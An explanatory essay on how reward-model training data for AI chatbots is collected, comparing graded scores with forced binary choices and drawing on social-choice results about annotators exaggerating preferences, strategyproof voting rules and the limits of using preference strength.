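# Forced choices between two answers: how they prevent exaggerated preferences and what information they lose

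## Scores, comparisons and the strength of a preference

Companies that build AI chatbots train them partly on people's judgments of their answers. These people, called annotators, read a question and a pair of answers, and the company can ask for their opinion as a score or a forced choice. A score is a number for each answer or for the gap between the two. A forced choice allows only "A is better" or "B is better", with no way to record a tie or say how much better one answer is. Scores carry more information when annotators give them honestly, but an annotator who cares about the result can inflate them. A forced choice prevents this, but a strong preference then counts no more than a faint one.

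### From an opinion to a trained model

Engineers call the usual method reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into three steps. The process starts with a language model that has only learned to continue text. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", one such model named George W. Bush and then produced unrelated text about executive orders and plant breeders' rights. So engineers first train the model on examples of questions with good answers, until it reliably answers questions. In the second step, annotators judge answers, and engineers use the judgments to train a separate reward model, which takes a question and an answer and outputs a single number. The reward model is usually a copy of the first model with a new final layer. In the third step, the chatbot writes answers to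 many questions, the reward model gives each answer a number, and a learning algorithm adjusts the chatbot to make answers with high numbers more likely.

Annotators influence the chatbot only through the reward model, which has to extend their verdicts to answers nobody has read. The size of the rewards it assigns matters as well as their order. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives the idealised result of the third step, in which engineers also penalise the chatbot for straying from its starting point. If one answer's reward exceeds another's by g, training multiplies the odds of the first against the second by exp(k·g), where k is larger when the penalty is weaker. A gap of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7 when k is 1 and by almost 150 when k is 5. An error that looks minor in the reward model can therefore greatly change what the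 chatbot writes.

Human opinion matters most when nothing else can settle which answer is better. Lambert gives the example of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, written by different chatbots, which no test can rank. For mathematics and code, a program can often check the answer, and developers increasingly reward correctness directly. AI models also supply much of the feedback that people used to give. Lambert therefore describes RLHF as only one part of how developers now finish training a model. It is used mainly for style, tone and other qualities that are hard to check, and people can disagree about these without anyone being wrong.

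### The same judgment, recorded twice

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), a study from the chip company NVIDIA, collected both scores and comparisons from the same annotators. They first rated each of two answers on a five-point scale for helpfulness and several other qualities. They then compared the two, choosing among six grades that ran from "Response 1 is much better" (−3) to "Response 2 is much better" (+3). The team left out a zero, or tie, to discourage noncommittal answers and make annotators look harder at small differences, although annotators could still declare both answers invalid. If only the direction of such a comparison is kept, and not its grade, the result is a forced choice.

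Two imaginary annotators illustrate what each format records. The first finds answer A a little better than B, and the second finds B far better than A.

| | Score for A | Score for B | Score for the gap | Forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator | 4 | 3 | −1 (A slightly better) | A |
| Second annotator | 1 | 5 | +3 (B much better) | B |

The separate scores give two numbers per person, and subtracting them gives gaps of 1 and 4. They also show that the second annotator thought A was bad in absolute terms. No comparison can show this, because the winner may simply be the less wrong of two wrong answers. The graded comparison gives one signed number per person, and its short scale reduces the 4-to-1 ratio between the gaps to 3-to-1. The forced choice records only a letter per person, so one A and one B cancel out.

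Comparing two answers directly can reveal some differences that scoring them separately misses. In the NVIDIA data, the graded comparisons correlated closely with the differences in helpfulness scores (0.90). But when two answers had the same helpfulness score, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. A five-point scale is coarse, so two answers can both deserve a 3 even when one is plainly nicer to read.

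The data used to train a reward model can also differ from what annotators see on the screen. Lambert reports that developers commonly train on comparisons and keep ratings as supplementary information. Some early work, including Anthropic's, collected preferences on an eight-point scale but kept only which response the annotator preferred for training, which in effect turned each rating into a forced choice.

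### Ordinal data, cardinal data and average utility

Economists call data ordinal if they show only which option a person prefers, and cardinal if they also show by how much. Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, explains that an ordinal scale lets us compare only levels ("A is above B"), while a cardinal scale also lets us compare gaps ("A is further above B than C is above D"). The strength, or intensity, of a person's preference is the size of such a gap, or how much better one answer is than another for that person.

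The strength of a preference can be defined in terms of behaviour, using choices between gambles. Suppose a person's preference for A over B is stronger than their preference for C over D. On the standard theory of choice under risk, they will then prefer a coin toss between A and D to a coin toss between B and C, because the gain from having A instead of B outweighs the loss from having D instead of C. Harsanyi records, and rejects, an objection from Kenneth Arrow and John Rawls that such choices merely reveal attitudes to gambling and carry no moral weight. Whether or not the objection is right, the answers to some questions depend on how strong a preference is, but the answer to a single "which is better?" does not.

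Strength of preference matters even for one person with stable tastes, because a chatbot version is released as a whole, not answer by answer. One version may fix a factual error on one question, while another may improve the style on a different question, and somebody has to choose between them. Comparisons can show that the person prefers the corrected answer to the wrong one and the stylish answer to the clumsy one, but not which improvement is worth more. Whitfill (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, uses this kind of trade-off to motivate a proof that no algorithm working from ordinal comparisons alone can systematically find the version people like best.

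When many people are involved, the same trade-off arises between them, and judging it requires a measure. The measure used here is average utility, the mean of how good an outcome is for each person. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, call high average utility a minimal requirement for a system that serves people with different tastes. But this measure is contestable. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everybody with one worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the other half. The averages are equal, but anyone who minds inequality will prefer the first answer.

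### How choices turn into numbers

Scores give the reward model something to imitate directly. Engineers can train it to predict the score an annotator would give, penalising the square of the error. A forced choice contains no number, yet the reward model must still output one. Most developers bridge the gap with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula for paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It supposes that each answer has a hidden value r and that the difference in value sets the probability of each choice:

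P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If A's value is 1 higher than B's, A has a 73% chance of winning. The formula uses only the difference, so adding 10 to both values doesn't change that chance. During training, each recorded choice raises the winner's value relative to the loser's, and the change is largest when the reward model had given the winner a low chance of winning.

The resulting scores look cardinal, but whether they measure anyone's strength of preference depends on where the randomness in the choices comes from. Halpern and colleagues point out that the standard method treats annotators as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a shared truth. Gölz and colleagues describe the result as the utility of a "mythical" user, the single person whose tastes would best explain everybody's choices. If A beats B in 60 comparisons out of 100, the formula returns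 the same difference in scores whether all the annotators lean slightly towards A but waver, or they form two camps that never waver.

### Sixty faint preferences against forty strong ones

If one hundred annotators compare answers A and B, sixty might prefer A by 1 unit and forty might prefer B by 4 units. This could happen if A opens with a joke that sixty find mildly amusing and forty find offensive.

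If everyone reports honestly how much they care, A gets 60 × 1 = 60 units of support and B gets 40 × 4 = 160. Choosing B over A raises average utility by (160 − 60) / 100, or 1 unit per person. A forced choice records sixty votes for A and forty for B, so A wins. On the five-point scale, the sixty could give A a 4 and B a 3, like the first annotator in the table, while the forty give A a 1 and B a 5. The mean scores would then be 2.8 for A and 3.8 for B.

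Collecting degrees of preference does not by itself ensure that the strong preferences of the forty are counted. To guard against careless work, the NVIDIA team kept only the three comparisons per item that agreed best with one another, averaged them and rounded the result. Suppose five annotators split in the same proportion as the hundred, with three answering "A slightly better" and two answering "B much better". The average of all five favours B, but the three that agree best are the mild votes for A, so the dataset records that A is slightly better. The team also dropped items where even the closest three differed by more than two grades. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, applied the same procedure to a successor dataset of about 40,000 items, partly because, they say, wide disagreement suggests the task was too subjective. Filtering is sensible if disagreement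 comes from error, but if the annotators want different things, it can delete the evidence that a minority has a strong preference. It also makes the published agreement figures look better. In the earlier dataset, a standard index of agreement rose from 0.49 on the raw comparisons to 0.88 after all the filtering.

Adding 60 and 160 assumes that one person's unit is the same size as another's. The economist Lionel Robbins influentially denied that anyone could make such comparisons meaningfully. Harsanyi thought the difficulty was exaggerated for the ordinary pleasures and troubles of life, but real for things like esoteric art. The assumption requires comparable units but no common zero, in the terms of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, so nobody has to know whether one annotator is happier overall than another. In the example, B stays ahead as long as a unit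 for B's supporters is worth more than three-eighths of a unit for A's. What follows assumes a common unit unless otherwise stated.

People may use the same rating scale differently. In the HelpSteer3 project, Wang and colleagues gave annotators from two contractors the same six grades. Scale AI's annotators tended to choose "better" for one answer or the other, while Translated's annotators, who handled the items in languages other than English, more often chose "slightly better". The team suspected that Scale AI might train its annotators to give firmer verdicts, but acknowledged that Translated's questions may have been easier, which would make the answers differ less. The contractor is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Scale AI's annotators had also labelled the earlier dataset, where the grades clustered around the middle. Whatever the cause, "much better" may mean different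 things from different groups, even when everyone is sincere.

### Which question to ask

A question to annotators can record how strongly they prefer an answer, or only which answer they prefer. When annotators have no interest in the result, the choice between the two forms is mostly about measurement. The NVIDIA team trained reward models on both kinds of data for the same questions and answers, and tested them on RewardBench, a benchmark that checks whether a reward model ranks the better of two answers first. The model trained on helpfulness scores reached 93.0%, and the plain Bradley–Terry model, trained only on which answer was preferred, reached 91.5%. A variant that gave stronger preferences more weight in training reached 92.7%. These differences are small enough that cost and convenience can reasonably determine which form to use.

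The decision matters most when annotators have a stake in the outcome. A contractor's employee who follows a written guideline, and may never use the finished product, has little reason to distort an answer. Users will live with the model that their answers help to produce, and they may answer with that in mind. The same is true of community members whom a developer consults about how a system should treat a contested subject. Lambert notes that chatbot applications now often collect preferences from people during everyday use.

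*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves that annotators can gain by misreporting their preferences under some existing training methods. One such method picks the behaviour that leaves the worst-off annotator as well off as possible. In the paper's example, two annotators each get a utility of 1/2 if both tell the truth. If the first misreports, their utility rises to 3/4 and the other's falls to 3/8. The sixty who mildly prefer A have a similar incentive if the developer asks them for scores, since overstating a gap of 1 could overturn B's lead.

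## Checking whether annotators gain by exaggerating

We can check whether a scoring scheme rewards exaggeration by changing one annotator's report, keeping everyone else's the same, and seeing whether that annotator actually prefers the new result. If overstating sometimes helps and never hurts, annotators who care about the result have a reason to do it. For example, suppose the developer asks the sixty people who faintly prefer A and the forty who strongly prefer B to each give one number from −5 (B is far better) to +5 (A is far better), adds up the numbers, and picks A if the total is positive.

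| Who exaggerates | Each of the sixty reports | Each of the forty reports | Total | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | +1 | −4 | −100 | B |
| Only the sixty | +5 | −4 | +140 | A |
| Only the forty | +1 | −5 | −140 | B |
| Everyone | +5 | −5 | +100 | A |

People with faint preferences gain the most from exaggerating because they have more room to do it. Each of the sixty can add 4 points to an honest report, while each of the forty can add only 1. If the forty stay honest, 26 exaggerators among the sixty can overturn B's lead. Once everyone reports an extreme, each person contributes 5 points however strongly they feel, and the total is just the difference in headcount multiplied by 5. A scale from −100 to +100 would give a total of 2,000 and the same winner. The developer gets the majority result, as with a forced choice, and may also mistake the sixty +5s for strong feelings.

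Scores can do worse than a forced choice if only some people exaggerate. Suppose sixty people prefer A by 3 units and forty prefer B by 1. A has both the majority and the higher average utility. But if the sixty report +3 and the forty exaggerate to −5, the scores sum to −20 and B wins.

In the original example, one of the sixty would change nothing by exaggerating alone, since reporting +5 instead of +1 moves the total only from −100 to −96. But annotators rarely know the total in advance. Exaggerating changes the winner when the other 99 reports add up to something between −5 and −1, because an honest +1 then leaves B ahead while a +5 puts A ahead. Otherwise, ties aside, both reports produce the same winner, so the annotator loses nothing by exaggerating.

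### Why the ends of the scale are the best reports

*A General Impossibility Theorem on Pareto Efficiency and Bayesian Incentive Compatibility* (Kikuchi and Koriyama, 2023) proves a general version of this argument. In its model, each option is worth between 0 and 1 to each person, and everyone reports a number in that range for every option. The rule multiplies each person's numbers by that person's weight, adds them up and picks the option with the highest total. "Extremization" means changing a report so that the favourite option gets 1 and the least liked gets 0. The paper's lemma is that a person with some weight, but no more than half of the total weight, never loses by extremizing, whatever the others report, and gains on average if the others' reports could take any values.

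An annotator never loses by exaggerating. Raising the favourite's score can change the result only by making the favourite win where another option would have won, and lowering the score of the least liked option can only stop that option from winning.

The gain is easiest to see with two answers. Suppose an annotator with weight λ truly values A above B by g, and reports a gap of d. A wins if λd is larger than B's lead among everyone else. Write G(x) for the probability that this lead is smaller than x. Compared with getting B for certain, the annotator's expected gain is

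g × G(λd)

A larger reported gap d raises G, so the best report is the largest gap the scale allows. The true strength g multiplies the whole expression, so it doesn't affect which d is best. An annotator with a g of 0.05 should therefore report the same gap as one with a g of 0.9, so strategic scores carry no information about strength.

Limiting an annotator to half the weight ensures that the others could always outvote them. By contrast, if an annotator with a weight of 0.6 honestly reports a gap of 0.7 in favor of A, they contribute 0.42, and the others can contribute at most 0.4 against it. A wins without exaggeration, so the annotator gains nothing by exaggerating. With a hundred equally weighted annotators, each has a weight of 0.01, far below the limit.

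The lemma determines the scores for the best and worst options but not for any in between, so when there are only two options it determines both scores. Reporting 1 for the preferred answer and 0 for the other is a weakly dominant strategy, meaning that no other report ever does better and every other report sometimes does worse. Under this strategy, scoring two answers amounts to a forced choice between them.

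### Why a cleverer rule does not solve the problem

Kikuchi and Koriyama show that, for a single decision without payments, the only rule that uses honest scores well and also keeps them honest is dictatorship, which always picks one particular person's favourite. A developer therefore can't get both by replacing a weighted sum with another formula, unless that formula is a dictatorship.

They judge efficiency before people know their own preferences. A rule is efficient if no other rule would raise somebody's expected utility without lowering anybody else's. Suppose an annotator has a 60% chance of being one of the sixty and a 40% chance of being one of the forty. Choosing A instead of B changes this person's expected utility by 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 4 = −1. Everybody in that position would want a rule that picks B, even though most of them will turn out to prefer A.

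The theorem uses a mild standard of honesty, which requires only that telling the truth be best on average, given what a person expects of the others and assuming the others do the same. Given the lemma, the proof is short. Any rule that is efficient in advance must maximise some weighted sum of people's utilities. Unless one person has all the weight, somebody has a positive weight of at most half, and that person gains by extremizing.

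The theorem applies to any finite number of people and options, with at least two of each. It assumes that each person's utilities are known only to that person and that every combination of utilities is possible. People's preferences can be correlated, as they would be among annotators from the same community; earlier versions of the result required independence or a limited number of people or options. The theorem no longer applies if a developer introduces payments, or links many decisions through a limited budget so that exaggerating on one question reduces a person's influence on another.

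The alternative is to accept some inefficiency. Kikuchi and Koriyama cite a result by Patrick Schmitz and Thomas Tröger for votes between two options, in a setting that is symmetric across options and voters. Majority voting gives the best average result of any rule that meets the same standard of honesty if voters' preferences are independent, but another rule may do better if they are correlated.

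Groups, like individuals, can gain by exaggerating. *The Winner-Take-All Dilemma* (Kikuchi and Koriyama, 2022) studies groups that each control a block of votes and decide how to divide it between two options. Each group does best by giving its whole block to the option most of its members prefer, whatever the other groups do. Yet if no group has half the total votes, some other arrangement would make every group better off in expectation. All but two American states do this in presidential elections, with rules that give every electoral vote to the statewide winner, however close the popular vote. In 2004 Colorado's voters rejected a proposal to divide the state's electoral votes proportionally, with only 34.1% in favour. A developer who lets community organisations report their members' preferences should expect them to present divided opinion as united.

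### Why finer scales do not help

A more detailed scale adds little in large elections with many candidates when voters are strategic. In *Preference Intensity Representation*, Núñez and Laslier (2014) study rules under which voters give points to candidates and the highest total wins. They call a ballot extremal if it does not treat all candidates alike and is not a mixture of other permitted ballots. On a scale from 0 to 10, a score of 5 is an equal mixture of 0 and 10, so an extremal ballot gives every candidate either 0 or 10. They prove that two rules with the same extremal ballots, apart from the size of the units, are strategically equivalent in large elections. This means that the rules have matching equilibria, or patterns of voting in which nobody gains by switching ballots, and that matching equilibria elect the same candidates.

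One ballot in a large election barely affects how close the race is, so the chance that it decides between two candidates is proportional to the difference in points it gives them. Two extra points help twice as much as one, so a voter who wants to help a candidate should give the top score. A voter content to give a 5 would be equally content with a coin toss between 0 and 10. For strategic voters, scoring from 0 to 10 is therefore equivalent to approval voting, in which voters only mark the candidates they accept. Dividing a fixed budget of points among the candidates is equivalent to casting one ordinary vote, so a budget within a single election gives strategic voters no reason to show how strong their preferences are.

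The equivalence fails in small electorates. Núñez and Laslier construct an election with seven voters, three candidates and scores of 0, 1 or 2. Two of the voters value the first candidate at 0, the second at 6 and the third at 1. They give the second candidate 2 points and the third 1, which keeps the third tied with the first, for an expected value of about 1.11. Giving the third candidate 2 points would make that candidate win outright, for a value of 1. Giving the third candidate 0 points would let the first win in two cases out of three and tie with the second in the other, for an expected value of 1.

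This exception applies only to the middle candidate. The voters still use the ends of the scale for their best and worst candidates, as the extremization lemma requires, so the exception does not prevent exaggeration in a small panel comparing two answers. An earlier version of the paper, *Overstating*, adds that even in small electorates, extra grades do not greatly change which candidates can win.

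### How much people exaggerate in practice

Reward models trained on scores with a squared-error penalty learn to predict the average score an answer receives. Each score therefore moves the result a little, even when the answers aren't nearly tied. Economists have tested how people behave under averaging by paying each person more the closer the group's average came to a target assigned to that person.

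De Sinopoli, Iannantuoni and colleagues (2018), in *A Two-Party System under the Proportional Rule is Possible*, ran such an experiment with 168 students in Milan. In groups of 21, each player received a position from 0 to 20 and chose a number in the same range. The result was the average of the chosen numbers, and players earned more the closer it came to their own position. Each played 25 rounds. Among players who knew that the positions were spread evenly, 44.4% of choices went to the end of the scale on the player's own side, and only 8.9% matched the player's true position. (These figures leave out players at 0, 10 and 20, for whom the honest and strategic choices coincide.)

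Players exaggerated more when they could see results. In the opening rounds, without feedback, only about a quarter of choices were fully extreme. In the version where players did not know how the positions were spread, the share rose from 30% in the first two rounds with feedback to 51% in the fourth and fifth. It rose from 39% to 60% over the next five rounds.

Many of the extreme choices were slight exaggerations. Players within three steps of an end of the scale chose that end 58% of the time, while those one or two steps from the centre chose an end only 23% of the time. The payoffs don't explain this difference, because players near the centre have more to gain by exaggerating. If the others average 10, a player at 12 can move the result to 10.10 by being honest or to 10.48 by choosing 20, while a player at 18 can move it to 10.38 by being honest or to the same 10.48 by choosing 20.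 People may be reluctant to stray far from the truth. If 23% of the sixty weak supporters of A jumped from +1 to +5 and everyone else stayed honest, about 14 people would exaggerate, too few to overturn B's lead. The higher rates that players reached after practice could be enough.

*Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems* (Puppe and Rollmann, 2021) reports even less honesty under averaging. In its experiment, 120 people in groups of five divided 100 units of money among three projects. Half the groups used the average of the proposals, and the other half used the median, or middle proposal, for each project, rescaled so that the amounts added up to 100. Only 6.2% of proposals were honest under averaging, compared with 19.0% under the median. In the rounds where players knew only their own preferences, honest proposals under averaging fell from 21% in the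 first round to 2% in the fifth. People also earned more under the median, averaging 39.3 points per round against 33.3, although the experimenters had chosen preferences for which both rules should in theory produce the same results.

The low honesty under the median suggests that a better rule may not produce truthful data. Honesty was among the best strategies for most players, yet four in five proposals were untrue. Many of these proposals did not hurt the players who made them, because a proposal far from the middle can often change without affecting the median. Some players said they had tried to irritate the others. De Sinopoli and colleagues found similarly low honesty in a separate group of 84 students, who chose their true position only 19.6% of the time when the median decided the outcome, even though honesty was always a best strategy.

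Exaggeration nearly disappeared outside the laboratory. Puppe and Rollmann (2022), in *Participation in Voting over Budget Allocations*, invited 510 students in Karlsruhe to divide real donations between a campus bicycle workshop and a garden. They put the students in groups of 17, with €100 per group, and used averaging for half the groups and the median for the rest. In all, 140 students voted. Exaggeration under averaging should have made those votes more spread out, but the two sets of votes did not differ significantly. When asked afterwards, five of the 74 voters under averaging (6.8%) and six of the 66 under the median (9.1%) said they had voted untruthfully. One of the five under averaging wanted €85 for the workshop, expected the result to be €51, and voted for €100.

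People may not admit to voting strategically, so the 6.8% could be too low, but the spread of the votes does not depend on what they admit. These students voted once, saw no earlier results and received no money for getting their way, whereas the laboratory players had practice, feedback and a cash reward for moving the result. Neither group judged chatbot answers, and a proof that people can gain by misreporting does not show how many annotators would do it.

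### Which annotators are likely to exaggerate

Annotators with a stake in the result are more likely to exaggerate if they understand how their scores affect it. A user who sees the chatbot change after each round of scoring is in a similar position to the players in Milan once they received feedback. Someone who never learns how the company combines the scores knows less about how exaggerating would change the result.

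Keeping the rule obscure gives limited protection. For one set of preferences in Puppe and Rollmann's 2021 experiment, some players could pull the average their way only by supporting a project that was not their favourite. With those preferences, only 10.8% of proposals under averaging matched the predicted strategy, compared with 35.8% across all the sets. But 27.8% were best responses to the previous round's result, so many players had found a way to gain by misreporting without working out the theory.

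Each annotator's influence depends on how many reports the developer combines. If five annotators score an item and one moves from −1 to −3, the average shifts by 0.4; with a hundred annotators, it shifts by 0.02. If a company keeps only the three closest of five reports, as NVIDIA did, an annotator who exaggerates alone risks losing all influence, but three who exaggerate together do not. People may also misjudge their influence. Puppe and Rollmann classified 81% of the Karlsruhe students who voted under averaging as overestimating theirs.

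When each person has little influence, even a small reward for accuracy can outweigh the gain from exaggerating. If an inflated score has a one in a thousand chance of winning an annotator 1 unit of utility, the expected gain is 0.001 units, so a bonus of 0.01 units would deter exaggeration. However, nobody can check a score against a person's private preference. Companies can compare it with a written guideline or with other annotators' scores, but a bonus for agreeing with the majority would penalise the forty for an honest −4.

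## What a forced choice blocks and which lies it still allows

When people choose between two answers and the majority wins, an annotator can lie only by voting for the answer they like less. Suppose one of the sixty people who faintly prefer A votes for B. A loses a vote and B gains one, which can make A lose but can never help A win. This is true however the other 99 people vote, so nobody needs to guess what they will do. Groups can't gain by lying either, because people who all want A help it most by voting for it.

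A rule is incentive compatible if nobody gains by answering untruthfully. Majority voting between two answers is strategyproof, which is a stricter standard: honesty is best whatever other people report. Kikuchi and Koriyama's theorem uses a weaker standard, under which honesty only has to be best on average across the reports others might make.

A strategyproof rule for choosing between two options can't take into account how strongly people prefer one. Schmitz and Tröger (2010), in *The (Sub-)Optimality of the Majority Rule*, prove that if such a rule treats everyone alike, A's chance of winning depends only on how many people prefer A. Their proof changes one person's reported strength at a time. If reporting +5 instead of +1 raised A's chance for some set of other reports, a person with a true +1 would sometimes report +5. If it lowered A's chance, a person with a true +5 would sometimes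 report +1. So changing one person's reported strength can't affect A's chance, and neither can changing everyone's, one after another. The developer can still require more than a simple majority or let a randomly drawn annotator decide, but both rules use only which answer people prefer.

### Why honest rules cannot reward strength

Requiring honesty only on average still doesn't let a developer use the strength of preferences, because an honest rule must give everyone on the same side the same expected influence.

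Take one annotator, and let q(r) be the chance that A wins if this person reports r, averaged over what the others might report. If the annotator values A above B by v, reporting r brings an expected gain, compared with getting B for certain, of

v × q(r)

As with weighted sums of scores, v multiplies the whole expression, so everyone who prefers A wants the report that makes q largest, however strongly they feel. Under an honest rule, q must therefore have the same value, q_A, for every report on A's side and, by the same reasoning, a single value, q_B, for every report on B's side. q_A can't be smaller than q_B, or people would vote against their own side. The argument assumes that annotators' preferences are independent, so how strongly one annotator feels gives no information about how the others will vote.

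A rule can give strong and weak preferences equal influence on average and still let strength affect individual results. In an example from Schmitz and Tröger, two people each report −2, −1, +1 or +2, where positive numbers favour A and all four values are equally likely. The rule picks A if both prefer it, tosses a coin if the two numbers cancel out, and otherwise picks B. A person who reports +2 instead of +1 gains a coin toss against an opponent at −2 but loses one against an opponent at −1, so A's chance of winning is 5/8 either way.

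These effects on individual results add nothing to average utility. Azrieli, Jain and Kim (2025), in *Anonymous voting in a heterogeneous society*, write each person's expected utility under an honest rule in terms of a few averages. If p is the chance that the person prefers A, and s_A and s_B are their average strengths when they prefer A and when they prefer B, the expected utility, again compared with getting B for certain, is

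p × s_A × q_A − (1 − p) × s_B × q_B

The strength the person actually reports does not appear, so we can replace any honest rule that uses strengths with one that ignores them. For each possible division of people into supporters of A and supporters of B, we work out how often the original rule picks A, averaging over the strengths those people might have. The new rule uses only which answer each person prefers, and picks A just as often for each division. Each person's q_A and q_B stay the same, so the new rule is also honest and gives the same average utility.

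For a single decision between two answers, without payments and with independent preferences, a forced choice loses no information that the developer could have used honestly.

Azrieli and colleagues show that if all the annotators are statistically alike, the best rule that uses only directions is to choose A when the number of A's supporters times s_A exceeds the number of B's supporters times s_B. In the example of the sixty and the forty, s_A is 1 and s_B is 4, so A needs more than 80 of the 100 votes to win. It gets only sixty, so B wins, which is the answer with the higher average utility. The developer doesn't have to ask any of the hundred how strongly they feel, but does need to know the typical strengths from elsewhere, such as an earlier survey whose respondents had nothing to gain by exaggerating. If the two sides typically feel equally strongly, majority rule is best.

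If people's preferences are correlated, the best rule under which people answer honestly can look strange. Schmitz and Tröger describe three people choosing between A and B who usually agree and have faint preferences of strength 1. Occasionally, one of them disagrees with the other two, usually with a preference of strength 3. That outweighs the majority's combined strength of 2, so majority rule picks the worse option. A better rule picks B if an odd number of people vote for it and A otherwise, which gives a lone dissenter their choice.

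Voting honestly is best on average under this odd-number rule, because each person expects the other two to agree with each other. But suppose a supporter of B learns that the other two are split. If the supporter votes for B, B gets two votes, an even number, and A wins. If the supporter votes for A, B gets one vote and wins. Schmitz and Tröger therefore consider the rule fragile.

### When people are known to differ

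If the developer knows in advance that some annotators have more at stake than others, forced choices are still enough, as long as the developer can give people's votes different weights. Azrieli and Kim proved in 2014 that when there are two options and people's preferences are independent, the best rule that gives people no reason to lie is a weighted majority vote. The weights depend on how strongly each person typically feels, not on what they report about the current question.

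A developer may be unwilling or unable to use such weights, for example because everyone must have an equal vote or the annotators are anonymous. Azrieli and colleagues show that asking people how strong their preferences are can then help, provided there are at least three people. With two people, some rule that uses only which answer each prefers is always at least as good as any rule that also asks for strength and gets honest answers.

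In their example, three people decide whether to adopt a reform. For each of the two with high stakes, the reform is equally likely to be worth +10 or −100. For the third, who has low stakes, it is equally likely to be worth +1 or −1. Keeping things as they are is worth 0 to everyone. The rule must treat a report the same way no matter who sends it.

The best rule that uses only directions requires unanimity. If just two people want the reform, the third has a two-in-three chance of being someone who would lose 100, so rejecting it is better. All three want it with probability 1/8, and the total gain is then 10 + 10 + 1 = 21, so the rule's expected total gain is 21/8, or about 2.6.

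The cardinal rule also adopts the reform when the three reports, in any order, are 10, 10 and −1. This happens with probability 1/8 and adds 19/8, bringing the expected total to 40/8, or 5. To keep people honest, the rule also adopts the reform when the reports are 1, 1 and −100, and when all three are −100. Neither case arises if everyone tells the truth. If the other two people are honest, each person's chance of getting the reform depends on their report as follows.

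| Report | Chance of reform for a high-stakes person | Chance of reform for the low-stakes person |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| −1 | 0 | 1/4 |
| −100 | 0 | 1/4 |

Nobody can gain by changing their report while staying on the same side, which is what equal influence requires. The low-stakes person can't affect the chance that the reform passes. The group adopts the reform whenever both high-stakes people want it, which happens a quarter of the time and brings them a combined 20. The rule uses the size of the reports to identify who has high stakes, but a developer free to set weights would already have known this. A weighted vote would produce the same decisions if each high-stakes person had a weight of 110, the other person had a weight of 2, and the reform needed more than 201 to pass.

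In the formal version, each person has a tiny chance of holding any of the four values, and the expected totals approach 21/8 and 5 as that chance shrinks. Using strength of preference can almost double the expected total in this example if the values are scaled up suitably. With more people, it can increase the total by an even larger factor.

The rule depends on everyone knowing the probabilities. Suppose the low-stakes person actually favours the reform 70% of the time, not 50%. A high-stakes person who values it at 10 gets it 50% of the time by being honest, because the other high-stakes person must also want it. If they report 1 instead, they get it whenever the low-stakes person favours it, which is 70% of the time. In half of those cases, the other high-stakes person loses 100. A fairly ordinary error in estimating one person's views therefore makes lying worthwhile. Azrieli and colleagues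 acknowledge this dependence, and note that requiring honesty to be the best choice whatever others report would rule out using strength of preference. Developers rarely know annotators' preferences this precisely, so the example is better evidence that the theorem has a limit than that scores are practical.

### When there are three or more answers

A chatbot can give many answers to the same question, and a reward model has to rank them all. Annotators choose between only two answers at a time, but the training method combines their choices, so a vote between answers B and C can affect whether answer A beats B. Annotators can therefore gain by sometimes choosing the answer they like less.

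One way to combine people's choices is to compute each answer's Borda score, the share of comparisons it wins against randomly drawn rivals. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) reports that standard Bradley–Terry training in effect ranks answers by this score. Suppose A is again the answer with the joke, B gives the same information without one, and C is a clumsier version of B. The sixty prefer A to B and B to C, while the forty prefer B to C and C to A. Each person compares all three pairs.

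| | Everyone is honest | 21 of the sixty choose C over B | All sixty choose C over B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda score of A | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Borda score of B | 70% | 59.5% | 40% |
| Borda score of C | 20% | 30.5% | 50% |

If everyone is honest, B wins. The sixty can't raise A's score, because they already choose A in every comparison, but they can lower B's by pretending to prefer C to B. A wins if at least 21 of them do this. If all sixty do it, C also overtakes B, although all hundred annotators think B is better than C. A chatbot trained on the resulting ranking may give more clumsy answers.

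Combining the comparisons differently would not solve the problem in general. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, proved in the 1970s, shows that a strategyproof rule must be a dictatorship if it doesn't use chance and at least three options can win. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen (2018), in *Truthful Approximations to Range Voting*, point out that this remains true when voters give scores instead of rankings.

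Rules that use chance have only slightly more freedom. Gibbard later showed that strategyproof rules based on rankings must be lotteries over two kinds of simple rule. In one kind, only one voter's ranking counts, and in the other, only two fixed options can win. For example, a developer could draw two answers at random and hold a majority vote between them. Nobody would have a reason to lie, but the best answer could not win unless it was drawn.

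With three options, an honest rule can also make some use of how strong people's preferences are. Kikuchi and Koriyama explain that a person can reveal how good the middle option is compared with the other two, because that affects their choices between lotteries. If all of their preferences double in strength, those choices stay the same, so a rule that responded to the doubling would give them a reason to fake it.

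Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen use a lottery in which one randomly drawn voter reports how much they value their middle option, on a scale where their favourite is worth 1 and their least liked option 0. If the answer is a, the favourite wins with probability (4 − a²)/6, the middle option with probability (1 + 2a)/6, and the least liked option with probability (1 − a)²/6. A voter who values the middle option at 0.5 expects a value of about 0.79 by saying so, and only 0.75 by exaggerating to either 0 or 1.

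Mixing this lottery with one that picks a random voter's favourite guarantees more than 66% of the best possible total utility when there are many voters. No rule that uses only rankings and gives voters no reason to lie can guarantee more than 64.1%. The gain is small, and the calculation puts everyone on the same scale from 0 to 1, so the strong feelings of the forty count no more than the faint ones of the sixty. On that scale, a majority vote between two options always maximises total utility.

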